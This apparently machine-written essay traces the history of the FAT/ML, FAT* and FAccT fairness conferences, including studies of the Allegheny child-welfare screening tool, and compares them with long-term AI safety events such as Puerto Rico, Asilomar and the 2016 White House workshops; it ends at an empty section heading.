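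Chouldechova and colleagues proposed an "oracle test" to separate such worries from worries about accuracy. The test is to suppose that a machine could perfectly predict which children will enter foster care, and then consider which objections remain. Several would, since the predictions would not show whether placement was the right outcome, why a family was in trouble, or what help might keep the child at home.

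The data were also incomplete. The researchers knew what happened after an investigation, but not what an investigation would have led to for many of the calls that staff had closed without one. The tool had to score those calls too. Early checks on children who were reported again soon afterwards were encouraging but covered only part of this group.

In the first 11,157 calls after launch, supervisors cancelled almost one in four mandatory investigations, and some did so much more often than others. Even at the lowest scores, staff investigated more than a quarter of calls. Their decisions matched the ratings they had made before seeing the score much more closely than they matched the score. A new statewide hotline, whose calls the county handled differently, may partly explain this. The researchers concluded that "fairness is a process property", because a well-calibrated score doesn't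 help families if staff ignore it or follow it unevenly.

Neither an outside audit of the scores nor a cryptographic proof that the county had calculated each one correctly would have revealed this. A case study can show how staff use a score to make a decision about a family. It can also uncover mistakes like the misplaced siblings, which only someone with the training data could find. The disadvantage is that people with this much access often built the system, though in this case they published their own errors. One county's experience also may not apply to another where supervisors follow the scores more closely.

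### What later studies found about the Allegheny tool

Allegheny County replaced the first version of its screening tool in late 2018 and has updated the tool since. The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as still in use. The county commissioned an ethical review before launch and published an independent evaluation afterwards, which is close to what the social impact statement recommended. According to MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*, the evaluation found better accuracy for children whom staff chose to investigate and perhaps slightly worse accuracy for the rest.

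Staff had good reasons for some of their overrides. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a period when a technical fault produced wrong scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong ones. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the tool's recommendations would have been racially biased if followed without human judgement, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them.

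*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion from 79,725 neglect reports. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 percentage points. The reduction was largest for high-scoring reports, which are investigated by default. It lasted for those reports, but the overall gap partly returned in later years.

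To study removals from home, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group, because state law requires the county to investigate every such report regardless of its score. The racial gap in removals within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half, though this estimate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. For both races, staff less often closed cases that ended in foster care within six months. Two of the three authors had helped build the tool.

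These results are consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared staff using the tool with the tool alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff using the tool with the same office before it had the tool. Staff and software together may have been fairer than either alone.

The tool's effect on disabled people is a separate concern. Ho and Burke reported for the Associated Press that federal civil rights lawyers were examining it. The county said it had used data linked to disability because the data helped predict removals, and that it had sometimes taken such data out. Evolv had faced the same difficulty with commuting distance.

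In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple who had lost their child to foster care, according to NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tool. The couple's lawyers allege that a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county designed the process so that caseworkers would not see the scores, so if the allegation is true, that safeguard failed in this case.

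Most families could not make such a claim, because they never learn their scores. AP's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* reported that neither families nor their lawyers were allowed to know them. Withholding the scores falls well short of the explainability principle, even if the tool has made decisions fairer on average.

*The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the ACLU, examines how technical choices in the tool can act as policy decisions. In the 2018 case study, for example, the researchers reported the results of new learning algorithms along with their plan to extend mandatory investigations from the riskiest 15% of calls to the riskiest 25%. Such a change could send investigators to many more homes, and elected officials would normally make that decision.

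### Predicting risk or reducing it

In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) objected to the purpose of risk scores in criminal justice, where the argument over COMPAS had concentrated on bias and accuracy. They argued that even a perfectly fair and accurate forecast of crime would be the wrong thing to build, because a judge could use it to decide whom to lock up but would learn very little from it about how to make anyone less likely to offend.

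They supported this with a history of risk assessment. In the 1920s, clinicians interviewed offenders to find suitable treatment. In the 1970s, many officials lost faith in rehabilitation, and statisticians introduced scores based on facts that no treatment can change, such as age and criminal record. From the 1980s, designers added factors that treatment might address, such as drug use and unemployment. But they kept using regression, which identifies factors that correlate with crime but does not show what causes it.

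The right help depends on the cause of the problem, as it does for students who miss classes because they have jobs. If addiction leads to both unemployment and crime, treating addiction would do more good than a job programme. Barabas and colleagues proposed that researchers use machine learning to find possible causes and then test them in a causal model.

Punishment can be one of the causes of reoffending. In some research, high bail, which often keeps people in jail until trial, increased later reoffending. A court that jails people because of their risk scores may therefore cause some of the crime that the next version of the score will predict.

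One argument for better predictions is that officials have to make decisions now. A judge must release or detain a defendant, and hotline staff must investigate a call or close it. In NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, Erin Dalton, director of Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, says workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year on very imperfect information. According to the county, the ethical reviewers it hired thought that declining to use the most accurate method available would itself raise ethical problems. Another argument is that causal research is slow. It needs experiments or strong assumptions, and a programme that works in one city may fail in another.

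Prediction is therefore easiest to defend when an official must choose between two actions whose effects are well understood. Jail before trial doesn't meet that condition if it makes people more likely to offend. A child welfare investigation may not meet it either. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know the costs and benefits of investigations for families, so their favourable results show that investigations were better targeted but don't establish that they help. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) cites a study in which another child welfare algorithm, Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback, did not reduce later maltreatment.

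Barabas and colleagues are right that a more accurate score cannot settle this, and Chouldechova and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from their oracle test. But agencies can learn what helps without abandoning prediction. A county could keep using its score for urgent cases, offer some families near the cutoff practical support instead of an investigation, and compare how the children in both groups fare.

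## The first standalone conference in February 2018

FAT*, the community's first standalone conference, took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. Chouldechova and colleagues presented their study of the Allegheny County hotline there, and Barabas and colleagues presented their objection to risk scores.

In computing, an asterisk is a wildcard that can stand for any string of letters. Benthall explained that the one in FAT*, pronounced "star", signalled a wider range than that of the earlier workshops. The FAT* home page listed four of these: FAT/ML; FAT/Rec, on recommender systems, which suggest films or products; Ethics in NLP, on natural language processing, meaning software that handles human language; and Data and Algorithmic Transparency (DAT), which had met alongside FAT/ML in New York in 2016.

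The workshops already had people in common. Barocas, Venkatasubramanian and Gummadi were on the committee of the recommender workshop, now FAccTRec, and also joined the committee that chose the papers for FAT*. The programme chairs of FAT* acknowledged borrowing much of their call for papers from other events, including FAT/ML and Ethics in NLP.

FAT/ML continued after the first FAT* conference, meeting once more in Stockholm in July 2018. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) simplify this history in *Taking Stock at FAccT* when they write that the workshop series became a standalone ACM conference in 2018. The ACM joined only in 2019, and their list of workshops includes the one in 2018. They also place the 2017 workshop at KDD, which supports the indirect evidence that it met in Halifax.

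### What a separate conference offered authors

Before FAT*, researchers with a finished paper on fairness had to choose between a general conference and a four-page workshop paper. FAT* accepted papers of eight to ten pages and published them in its own proceedings. Its organisers had six weeks to review submissions, from 6 October to 17 November 2017, compared with nine days for the FAT/ML organisers in 2015.

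The programme chairs divided submissions into six topics, each with chairs who knew the subject. Danah boyd and the law professor Ryan Calo chaired "Law, Policy, and Social Science", so legal scholars could expect reviewers able to judge a legal argument. Authors who wanted to publish in a journal later could choose to publish only an abstract in the proceedings. The chairs did not tell reviewers who had chosen this option because they wanted reviewers to judge all papers by the same standard.

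FAT* also set its own rules on research ethics. These mattered for audits because an auditor who creates fake users, as Datta and colleagues did, deceives a company. In its call for papers, FAT* asked authors to avoid deception unless it was essential, to get consent from users whom a study put at risk, and to disclose audits afterwards. Approval from a university's ethics board might not be enough, since the committee could still weigh a paper's ethics alongside its technical quality.

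### The record of the two days

Most of the published figures come from a press release that the organisers issued on 30 January 2018, before the conference. The release is still on the ACM FAccT website, and other records largely confirm its figures.

| | Press release | Other records |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | Over 450 expected | 450, sold out |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 17 | 17, two of them as one-page abstracts |
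| Tutorials | 6 | 6 |
| Scientific committee | 46 | 46, not counting most of the chairs |
| Acceptance rate | Not given | 25% |

PMLR published all 17 papers in the proceedings, *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018). Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles wrote one of the two abstracts, on the "right to explanation". Researchers from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation, wrote the other with a colleague at a university. The press release wrongly gave FAT/ML's age as over four years; the Montreal workshop had taken place only three years and two months earlier.

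The acceptance rate and final attendance come from *CFP*, an email from Michael Ekstrand inviting papers for the following year. Ekstrand had chaired one of the six topics, so he was in a position to know. If FAT* accepted a quarter of its submissions, it received about 68 and was about as selective as NIPS had been in 2014. That selectivity helped authors whose universities judge a publication by how hard it is to get into.

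The field was still small. Ten of the 17 papers had at least one author who was also a chair or committee member, and Sorelle Friedler, who co-chaired the programme, was an author of two. Reviewers did not see authors' names, and such overlap is hard to avoid in a new field, but many of the people setting the standard for acceptance were also submitting their own papers.

The organisers paired each keynote speaker with a respondent from another discipline, according to the programme on the ACM FAccT website. Latanya Sweeney, who had studied the arrest ads, spoke first, and Jason Schultz of the law school responded. In her talk, "Saving Humanity", she argued that technology designers are the new policymakers, though nobody elected them. She asked in the abstract whether humanity itself is at risk. She was concerned with new products that were already rewriting laws and social values, rather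 than with long-term AI safety.

On the second day, Deborah Hellman, a law professor at the University of Virginia, surveyed how philosophers and legal scholars explain when discrimination is wrong. They disagree about this and about which evils discrimination law is meant to end. Computer scientists had proved two years earlier that they could not satisfy every definition of fairness at once, and Hellman showed them that lawyers had no agreed definition either. Cynthia Dwork responded to the talk.

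Two of the six tutorials were practical, on auditing closed systems and on reducing gender stereotypes in software that represents words as numbers. Another two explained real-world contexts to computer scientists. In one of these, a public defender, an entrepreneur and the statistician Kristian Lum discussed pretrial detention. The other two, including Arvind Narayanan's "21 Fairness Definitions and Their Politics", explained computer science to social scientists.

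The committee gave two best paper prizes. Menon and Williamson won the prize for a technical contribution with their work on the cost of fairness. Chouldechova and colleagues won the prize for a technical contribution "with an interdisciplinary lens" with the Allegheny study. Friedler said its combination of statistics and social context was the type of work FAT* hoped to encourage. Both prizes required a technical contribution, so a purely legal or philosophical paper, such as Reuben Binns's on the lessons of political philosophy, could not win either.

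### Benthall's criticism

Benthall thought the conference was a success and praised the papers on the hotline and on risk scores. He mainly complained that well-intentioned people were looking for "technical band-aids" for problems that were really social and economic.

He started from the proofs that definitions of fairness conflict. If no formula can settle what is fair, he argued, the choice is political, and better mathematics will not settle it either. He then argued that computer science explains little about why large technology companies have so much power or why they sometimes abuse it. Their executives, salespeople and shareholders respond to profits, regulation and customers. Even if engineers could build a perfectly fair system, the company might have business reasons not to use it. For example, a fairer algorithm for placing Google's job ads would not by itself have stopped advertisers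 from choosing an audience by sex.

Benthall also applied the term "progressive neoliberalism" to the conference. He borrowed it from the philosopher Nancy Fraser, who used it for an alliance between the technology sector and movements for the rights of particular groups. In his view, FAT* combined progressive ideas of fairness with a faith in computational solutions. He wanted the organisers to add a "J" to the name, for justice.

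Benthall was less convincing when he wrote that few papers criticised large companies directly and that the focus was often on software used by city governments. Three papers dealt mainly with public agencies: the hotline study, the objection to risk scores and a study of predictive policing, in which software tells police where to patrol. But three others, "Gender Shades" and two papers on discrimination in online advertising, dealt with the products of large companies. He had a better case about the kind of criticism, since none of the 17 titles mentions ownership, market power or the treatment of workers.

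He suggested that researchers avoided the companies because of their power. The companies' data may also have been harder to get. ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores under Florida's open-records law, and Allegheny County gave researchers its data, but companies seldom have to share theirs with outsiders.

Benthall's post also described many of the committee chairs as law professors, which is an exaggeration. Only three of the 20 chairs on ACM FAccT's list (Calo, Schultz and Amanda Levendowski) worked in law, though the 46 ordinary members included several more legal scholars.

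The five funders were Google, Facebook Research, the MacArthur Foundation, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative and H2O.ai, a software company. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares the technology industry's funding of research with the tobacco industry's, found that Google had supported the conference in each of its first three years, and that Microsoft and Facebook had each supported it in two. It argues that industry money can bias researchers without their noticing, as studies in other fields have found.

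According to ACM FAccT, the conference's current policy is to give sponsors no say in the programme and to accept only unrestricted funds. This prevents a company from vetoing a paper, but researchers could still avoid certain questions because they hope for a grant or a job. The 2018 programme offers little evidence of this, since the committee accepted critical papers on advertising and face analysis, though a programme cannot show which papers researchers decided not to write.

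### The organisers' aims and the changes of 2019 and 2020

Barocas, the general chair, said in the press release that the community was committed to "practical responses" to legal, policy and ethical problems. Benthall could have cited this as an example of what he disliked, but a county that already uses a risk score needs to know what to do about the score before anyone reforms the wider system.

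In January 2019 the executive and steering committees agreed on a fuller statement, a strategic plan with eight goals (ACM FAccT, 2019). These included being a leading place to publish, being a home for both computer scientists and people from other disciplines, and remaining "not beholden to anyone". The organisers wanted the conference to centre on social and technical problems with computer systems that make decisions, and to be a "big tent" open to many methods and many kinds of system.

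The organisers required papers to engage deeply with the social side of a problem, which partly met Benthall's complaint. They also required the problem to be "realistic over the near-term" and ruled out purely hypothetical ones. The plan does not mention AI safety, and the organisers may have had other speculative work in mind, such as puzzles about whom a driverless car should hit. But under the second requirement, a paper about a future machine that escapes human control had little chance of acceptance unless it showed that the danger was close.

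The 2019 conference had eight tracks. One, listed as "Law/Policy/Critical Analysis" in ACM FAccT's *ACM FAT\* 2019 Committees*, was for legal work and criticism from the humanities. The 2018 conference already had a topic for lawyers and social scientists, but it had not explicitly invited critics.

In 2020 the organisers went further and gave ACM FAT* separate tracks for law, the social sciences and humanities, practical experience, and education, alongside computer science. A paper that did well with its first reviewers also went to a committee member from a different track. A lawyer might therefore check whether a statistician's sentencing model made sense in a courtroom.

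*Look out for the FAT\*2020 CfP*, an email from a member of the new social sciences and humanities committee, describes the conference as evolving in response to critical scholarship. According to the email, this scholarship had shown that fairness takes more than "a computational tweak". Criticism like Benthall's was evidently one of the reasons for the change, though this does not mean that his post caused it.

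The 2020 meeting in Barcelona also had sessions called CRAFT, short for Critiquing and Rethinking Accountability, Fairness and Transparency. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020) describes one called "When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy", where a panel discussed how researchers and technology workers could refuse to make harmful systems. Skirpan and Gorelick had complained in 2017 that researchers paid almost no attention to this question. Another session was about disabled people, many of whom choose not to disclose a disability, which makes it hard to check whether software treats them fairly.

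Shin had attended all three conferences and enjoyed these sessions very much. The ordinary talks lasted eight minutes, and some computer scientists filled their slides with equations, which did not help the lawyers in the audience much. Shin also thought the conference should invite more people from the companies that researchers criticised, so that they would have to answer for their products and could help improve them.

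### The ACM and a new name

The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing, in January 2019, and the ACM has published the proceedings since then. FAT* kept its own governing committees, which choose each year's organisers and location under ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2020).

The organisers announced at the 2019 meeting that they would change the conference's name. They spent a year taking suggestions from the community and checking candidates, and chose FAccT. They gave "greater inclusion" as the reason and did not say what was wrong with FAT*, but presumably they no longer wanted a name that many people know as an insult. The by-laws date the change to 25 January 2020, two days before the Barcelona meeting opened, while the conference's website dates it to just after the meeting. The committees most likely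 adopted the name before they began using it in public.

### FAccT in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the conference was receiving more than ten times as many papers as in its first year. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025), and the 2026 figures from its *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026).

| Year | City | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
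|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | New York | About 68 (estimate) | 17 | 25% |
| 2024 | Rio de Janeiro | 725 | About 175 (estimate) | 24.1% |
| 2025 | Athens | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | Montreal | 985 | 325 | 33% |

The higher rate in 2026 followed a rule change that let reviewers, for the first time, ask authors to revise a paper and resubmit it within a few weeks, as journals do. The chairs accepted 109 papers in the first round and sent 304 back for revision, of which they later accepted 216. They saw the higher rate as a sign of good papers and of the benefits of revision.

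Reviewers were harder to find. Their number fell from almost 700 in 2025 to 640 in 2026, while submissions rose by 21%. Some reviewers suspected that authors had used AI to write their papers, which the ACM's rules did not allow at the time. These reviewers spent time enforcing the rules and would rather have spent it on the research. The chairs asked their successors to develop a systematic policy.

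Corporate funding remains controversial. In 2022, *Four Years of FAccT*, a study of the community, recorded concern about outsized industry connections. In 2023 the steering committee changed the by-laws to require the conference to publish how much each sponsor gives. The by-laws also ask organisers to aim to get no more than 20% of sponsorship money from any one sponsor. At the 2025 meeting, a member who criticised corporate funding received a standing ovation.

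Dudy and colleagues were in the room, and they had also started an online poll in which anyone in the community could propose statements and vote on them. The 128 voters were much more divided about corporate money than the ovation suggested. Only 3% agreed that FAccT should rely less on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees, and 72% disagreed. The voters were volunteers, and there were only about 6.5% as many of them as there were members of the conference's main online chat channel, so the poll cannot show what the whole community thinks.

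Of the papers accepted in 2026, 115 were mainly about evaluating systems, 100 about law, philosophy or power, and 78 about people's experience of those systems. Only 32 were mainly about building or deploying systems, which had been a large part of the early workshops' agenda.

The topics in ACM FAccT's 2026 call include "Sociotechnical approaches to AI safety" and value alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Neither was in the 2018 call. The 2026 call still includes the rule against purely hypothetical concerns.

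## How venues, agenda and tone compared with those of long-term safety events

The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's group near Boston, held its first conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. In January 2017 it held a larger one at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. At both, leading machine learning researchers met people who feared superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The table's attendance figures for both meetings are rough counts from the institute's lists of names.

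| | FAT/ML, 2014–2018 | FAT*, 2018 | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could attend | Anyone who registered | Anyone, until it sold out at 450 | About 80 invited guests | About 160 invited guests |
| Setting | Mostly rooms at larger conferences | A law school in New York | By the beach in San Juan | A conference centre by the Pacific |
| Papers | Short, reviewed, non-archival | Reviewed and published | No call for papers | No call for papers |
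| Funders | Usually the host event, for the room | Companies and foundations | A technology investor and two institutes | Three wealthy individuals, a grant-maker and a research centre |
| Main output | Papers | Papers | An open letter, research priorities and a grant programme | 23 principles |

### Who could attend

The Puerto Rico conference became public knowledge only after it ended, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To encourage candid discussion, the organisers said, they admitted no press and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). At Asilomar, they still discouraged guests from reporting who had said what, under an agreement they called a "FrieNDA". But Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, expected to post slides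 or videos of almost every talk, with the speakers' approval. FAT* planned to go further by streaming its sessions live for people who could not attend, according to ACM FAccT.

Scott Alexander's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, helps explain the secrecy. It reports that one of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety research. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had hidden his work on the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was also studying it in secret. Researchers with such worries might speak more freely in a closed room. The FAT/ML organisers had less to fear, because the President's advisers had asked for research like theirs.

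A student with no connections could send FAT/ML a four-page paper and have it judged anonymously, but had no equivalent way into the closed Puerto Rico conference. None of the seven people who organised FAT/ML in 2015 appears on the institute's lists for either conference.

At least one person took part in both kinds of event. At the Puerto Rico conference, the law professor Ryan Calo gave the opening talk on AI and the law, and he spoke again at Asilomar. In 2018 he co-chaired the FAT* topic for law, policy and social science.

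Both communities drew on people from outside computer science, but mostly from different fields. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) list economists, philosophers, a cosmologist, a hedge fund partner and a director of the consultancy McKinsey. FAT/ML recruited social scientists, discrimination lawyers and people who worked with civil rights groups. Researchers studying a hiring classifier need someone who knows how managers rate their staff, while those thinking about an economy run by machines are more likely to consult an economist.

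One exception was Howie Lempel, a guest in Puerto Rico who had clerked for the ACLU's National Prison Project and for public defenders in New Orleans. By then Lempel was investigating global catastrophic risks for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that later helped pay for Asilomar.

### Who paid

Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, supported the Puerto Rico conference together with the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which he had co-founded. He also sponsored Asilomar, along with Elon Musk, Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project and the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines.

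No company appears among the sponsors of either safety conference, whereas three of the five funders of FAT* in 2018 were companies. Critics of corporate money therefore have a more direct complaint against FAT*, even though its researchers were the ones testing companies' products. But companies took part in the safety conferences in other ways. Five of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee for Puerto Rico worked at Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, or Microsoft. Google's chief lawyer, Kent Walker, sat on a law panel at both conferences.

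Donors who funded long-term safety work also took part in its debates. Musk and Tallinn both spoke at the Puerto Rico conference, in a session on whether AI might rapidly improve itself, and both sat on the superintelligence panel at Asilomar. This doesn't show that money determined the speakers' views, since Tallinn had been backing work on such risks before the Puerto Rico conference.

The two groups of funders overlapped slightly. In early 2017 MIRI, the Berkeley institute where Yudkowsky worked, reported in its newsletter that MIT and Harvard had announced a fund for the ethics and governance of AI. The initiative that grew out of it helped fund FAT* a year later. Reid Hoffman, one of the fund's main donors, had spoken on an economics panel at Asilomar.

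After the Puerto Rico conference, the biggest difference between FAT/ML and the long-term safety events was money. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a worldwide research programme, according to its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). Two years later, about 25 grant holders presented their work at a two-day workshop just before the Asilomar conference. The institute could pay researchers to change subject, while FAT/ML could offer them an audience and a line on a CV.

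### What the meetings produced

FAT/ML and FAT* mainly produced papers, some of which reported audits. Participants in the Puerto Rico conference circulated an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. A member of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) listed both attending the conference and signing the letter.

Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, summarised what the grant holders had done since. The first item was value learning, which means having a machine learn what people want instead of writing down a goal for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed teaching the machine by demonstration. Owain Evans of Oxford pointed out that people act inconsistently and often badly, so a machine that takes their actions at face value will learn the wrong goal. Evans wanted the learning method to allow for human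 biases.

Evans used "biases" to mean errors of judgement rather than racial prejudice, but a firm that trains a classifier on its managers' past decisions has much the same problem. Fairness researchers could audit that firm's classifier. Value learning researchers did no audits because their subject offered no deployed system to test, and more money or an open call would not have changed that.

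Many safety researchers wrote papers, but the Future of Life Institute did not organise its conferences around them. Afternoons included two hours for small group discussions, which in Puerto Rico took place on the beach. This format was good for persuading the head of a laboratory to take a subject seriously, but it left outsiders with little to check.

### Five White House workshops in 2016

The US government's workshops on AI are a closer comparison, because the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held separate meetings on safety and on social questions within a few weeks. Inside Privacy's *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) listed four workshops, and OSTP later added a fifth at Stanford. The National Science and Technology Council's follow-up report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists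 the co-hosts.

| Workshop | Date in 2016 | City | OSTP's co-hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Law, and Governance | 24 May | Seattle | National Economic Council; University of Washington |
| AI for Social Good | 7 June | Washington, DC | Association for the Advancement of AI; Computing Community Consortium |
| Future of AI | 23 June | Palo Alto | Stanford University |
| AI Technology, Safety, and Control | 28 June | Pittsburgh | Carnegie Mellon University |
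| Social and Economic Impacts of AI | 7 July | New York | National Economic Council; New York University |

More than 2,000 people attended in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington meeting online. The Seattle workshop was free and open to anyone who registered, according to the Tech Policy Lab (2016), the university group that helped host it. The safety workshop in Pittsburgh was also public, so meetings on AI safety were not always closed.

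The topics still attracted different people. In Seattle the speakers included the legal scholar Jack Balkin and Kate Crawford, a researcher on the social effects of AI (Tech Policy Lab, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). The Washington meeting covered health, cities, the environment and public welfare. It also included a keynote on criminal justice by Lynn Overmann, a White House adviser (Wright and Hager, *White House OSTP Report*, 2016).

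In Pittsburgh, by contrast, most speakers discussed how to verify that software in cars and hospitals would work reliably. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, written by an attendee interested in the control of superintelligent machines, mentions university researchers, companies, the military, NASA and a few people who worked on long-term control, with 70 to 100 people in the audience at a time. Many speakers wanted to prevent accidents partly because an accident could frighten the public and lead to cuts in research funding. Andrew Grotto of the National Security Council compared such a reaction with Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops.

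Long-term safety was a minority interest even at this safety meeting. The audience was amused when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft called superintelligence the "elephant in the room". Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute explained how a machine with slightly wrong values could cause great harm. People listened politely but asked no questions about it in the panel that followed. Dario Amodei, then at Google, took a middle position. He considered the long-term dangers an extreme form of accident and thought the best way to prepare for them was to make current systems safe.

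The government had therefore covered fairness and safety in separate workshops, but both dealt mainly with systems that existed or soon would. The full title of the New York meeting included the phrase "in the Near Term". Ed Felten, the White House official behind the Pittsburgh workshop, had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop.

The National Science and Technology Council again discussed fairness and safety together in a chapter called "Fairness, Safety, and Governance". It named justice and fairness as a common theme of the Washington, Seattle and New York meetings, where ProPublica's story about COMPAS was a frequent example. It also argued that fairness and safety were technically related, since in both cases engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and produce evidence that they have succeeded. One example of unintended behaviour was photo software that labelled some dark-skinned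 people as gorillas despite testing well overall. Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon had suggested in Pittsburgh that engineers list the bad outcomes they could think of and test for each one, a safety engineering method that would also have helped with the photo software.

The council wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term would be almost the same whether or not the fears were justified, because work on today's security and safety problems was the best preparation for larger ones. Amodei's position offers some support for this. But the argument is weaker for measures that make sense only if the fears are justified, such as strict controls on systems that can redesign themselves, which guests at Asilomar endorsed three months later.

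### Two sets of principles

Both communities had written down principles by early 2017, and neither document came from an open call. Thirteen researchers drew up *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* in the summer of 2016 at an invitation-only seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar had 39 participants, most of them computer scientists, according to Rohde's *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (2018), a comparison for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. FAT/ML published the principles on its website.

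The Asilomar principles went through more rounds. The organisers compiled a list from existing reports, surveyed the guests before the conference and had small groups revise the wording over lunch. They then polled everyone on each version and kept only principles with at least 90% support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). That left the 23 principles in the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).

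| | FAT/ML Principles | Asilomar AI Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Errors, and discriminatory or unjust effects on particular groups | Many harms, from loss of privacy to an arms race and human extinction |
| Person responsible | A designated person whom users can contact | "Designers and builders", as "stakeholders" in the moral implications |
| Time horizon | Design, launch, use and retirement of one product | A system's working life, and "the decades and centuries ahead" |

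The sentencing of Paul Zilly, the Wisconsin man whose COMPAS scores had worried a judge, shows the practical difference. Under the FAT/ML Principles, the company selling the score would have given him someone to complain to and published its error rates by race. Asilomar's eighth principle would have entitled him to a satisfactory explanation that a competent human authority could check, but it would not have required error rates by race. None of the 23 Asilomar principles contains the word "bias" or "discrimination".

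Rohde thought the FAT/ML document's great strength was its practical steps, and that most of the Asilomar principles did not specify who should act on them. But Rohde also criticised the FAT/ML document for addressing only developers and product managers. In Zilly's case, a court had chosen to use the score, and the developers could not answer for that choice. Neither document explains how to ban a system that fails to meet its standards.

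The comparison would reverse for a system that rewrites its own code to become more capable. Asilomar's 22nd principle calls for "strict safety and control measures" on such systems. FAT/ML's "Principles for Accountable Algorithms" included a question for developers about worst cases, but only "realistic" ones, and a developer in 2016 could reasonably have left out such a system. The first post-launch review it recommended might also have come too late.

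Only five of the Asilomar principles are under the heading "Longer-term Issues", although the document is better known for its long-term concerns. The most important for setting priorities is the 21st, under which efforts against catastrophic risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". The philosopher Patrick Lin, who signed the principles, explained the difficulty with this one to Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had only a 0.000001% probability, or one in 100 million. If it killed all of the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected number of deaths would be 75. Counting people who would otherwise be born later could make the number enormous, and the principle does not specify whether to count them.

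Lin also noticed that principles about benefiting as many people as possible assume that ethics means adding up good and bad results. That approach can permit serious harm to a small group if enough other people gain. Fairness researchers started from a concern for such groups, as Hardt had with the filter for fake names, whose low overall error rate hid its failures on a minority. The Asilomar document considers more than totals, since its 11th principle mentions dignity and rights, but it gives no method for finding out who is harmed.

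Some of the Asilomar principles' vagueness came from the voting. A sentence that nine in ten of a group including Musk, a Human Rights Watch official and the heads of rival laboratories can accept is likely to be general. In FAT/ML's case, thirteen researchers who shared a concern with accountability could be more specific. Alexander called most of the Asilomar principles "generic platitudes", but heard that the discussion at some tables had become heated. People could also support a principle while disagreeing about its purpose. The computer scientist Dan Weld signed the principle against assuming limits on future AI, but was bothered by what it implied and worried much more about lost jobs.

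### Agenda and tone

Alexander joked that the organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference had offered people free food to discuss autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and unemployed Go players, and then managed to "sandwich an afternoon on superintelligence into the middle", so that guests could tell their friends they had come for the Go players. The joke applies almost as well to the Puerto Rico conference, since both had five main sessions of three hours, with economics early on, superintelligence in the fourth session and law at the end.

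More of the programme concerned the distant future than the joke suggests. Each conference also had a session on when machines would match human intelligence, and the workshop before Asilomar was largely technical safety research. Still, the near-term sessions were substantive. Most of the economists there seemed convinced that automation was already eliminating jobs, and Alexander was surprised that a separate panel of economists, though uncertain, leaned the same way.

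The Asilomar organisers wrote much less formally than FAT/ML's. Their schedule invited early arrivals to "come chill & meet old and new friends!", while the FAT/ML call for papers from a few months earlier asked for "computationally rigorous methods". This probably had more to do with the type of event than with beliefs about AI, since the Asilomar organisers were writing to invited guests and FAT/ML's had to tell strangers what reviewers would accept. The speakers in Pittsburgh also worked on safety, and they talked about hazard analysis and software testing.

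### Where the contrast breaks down

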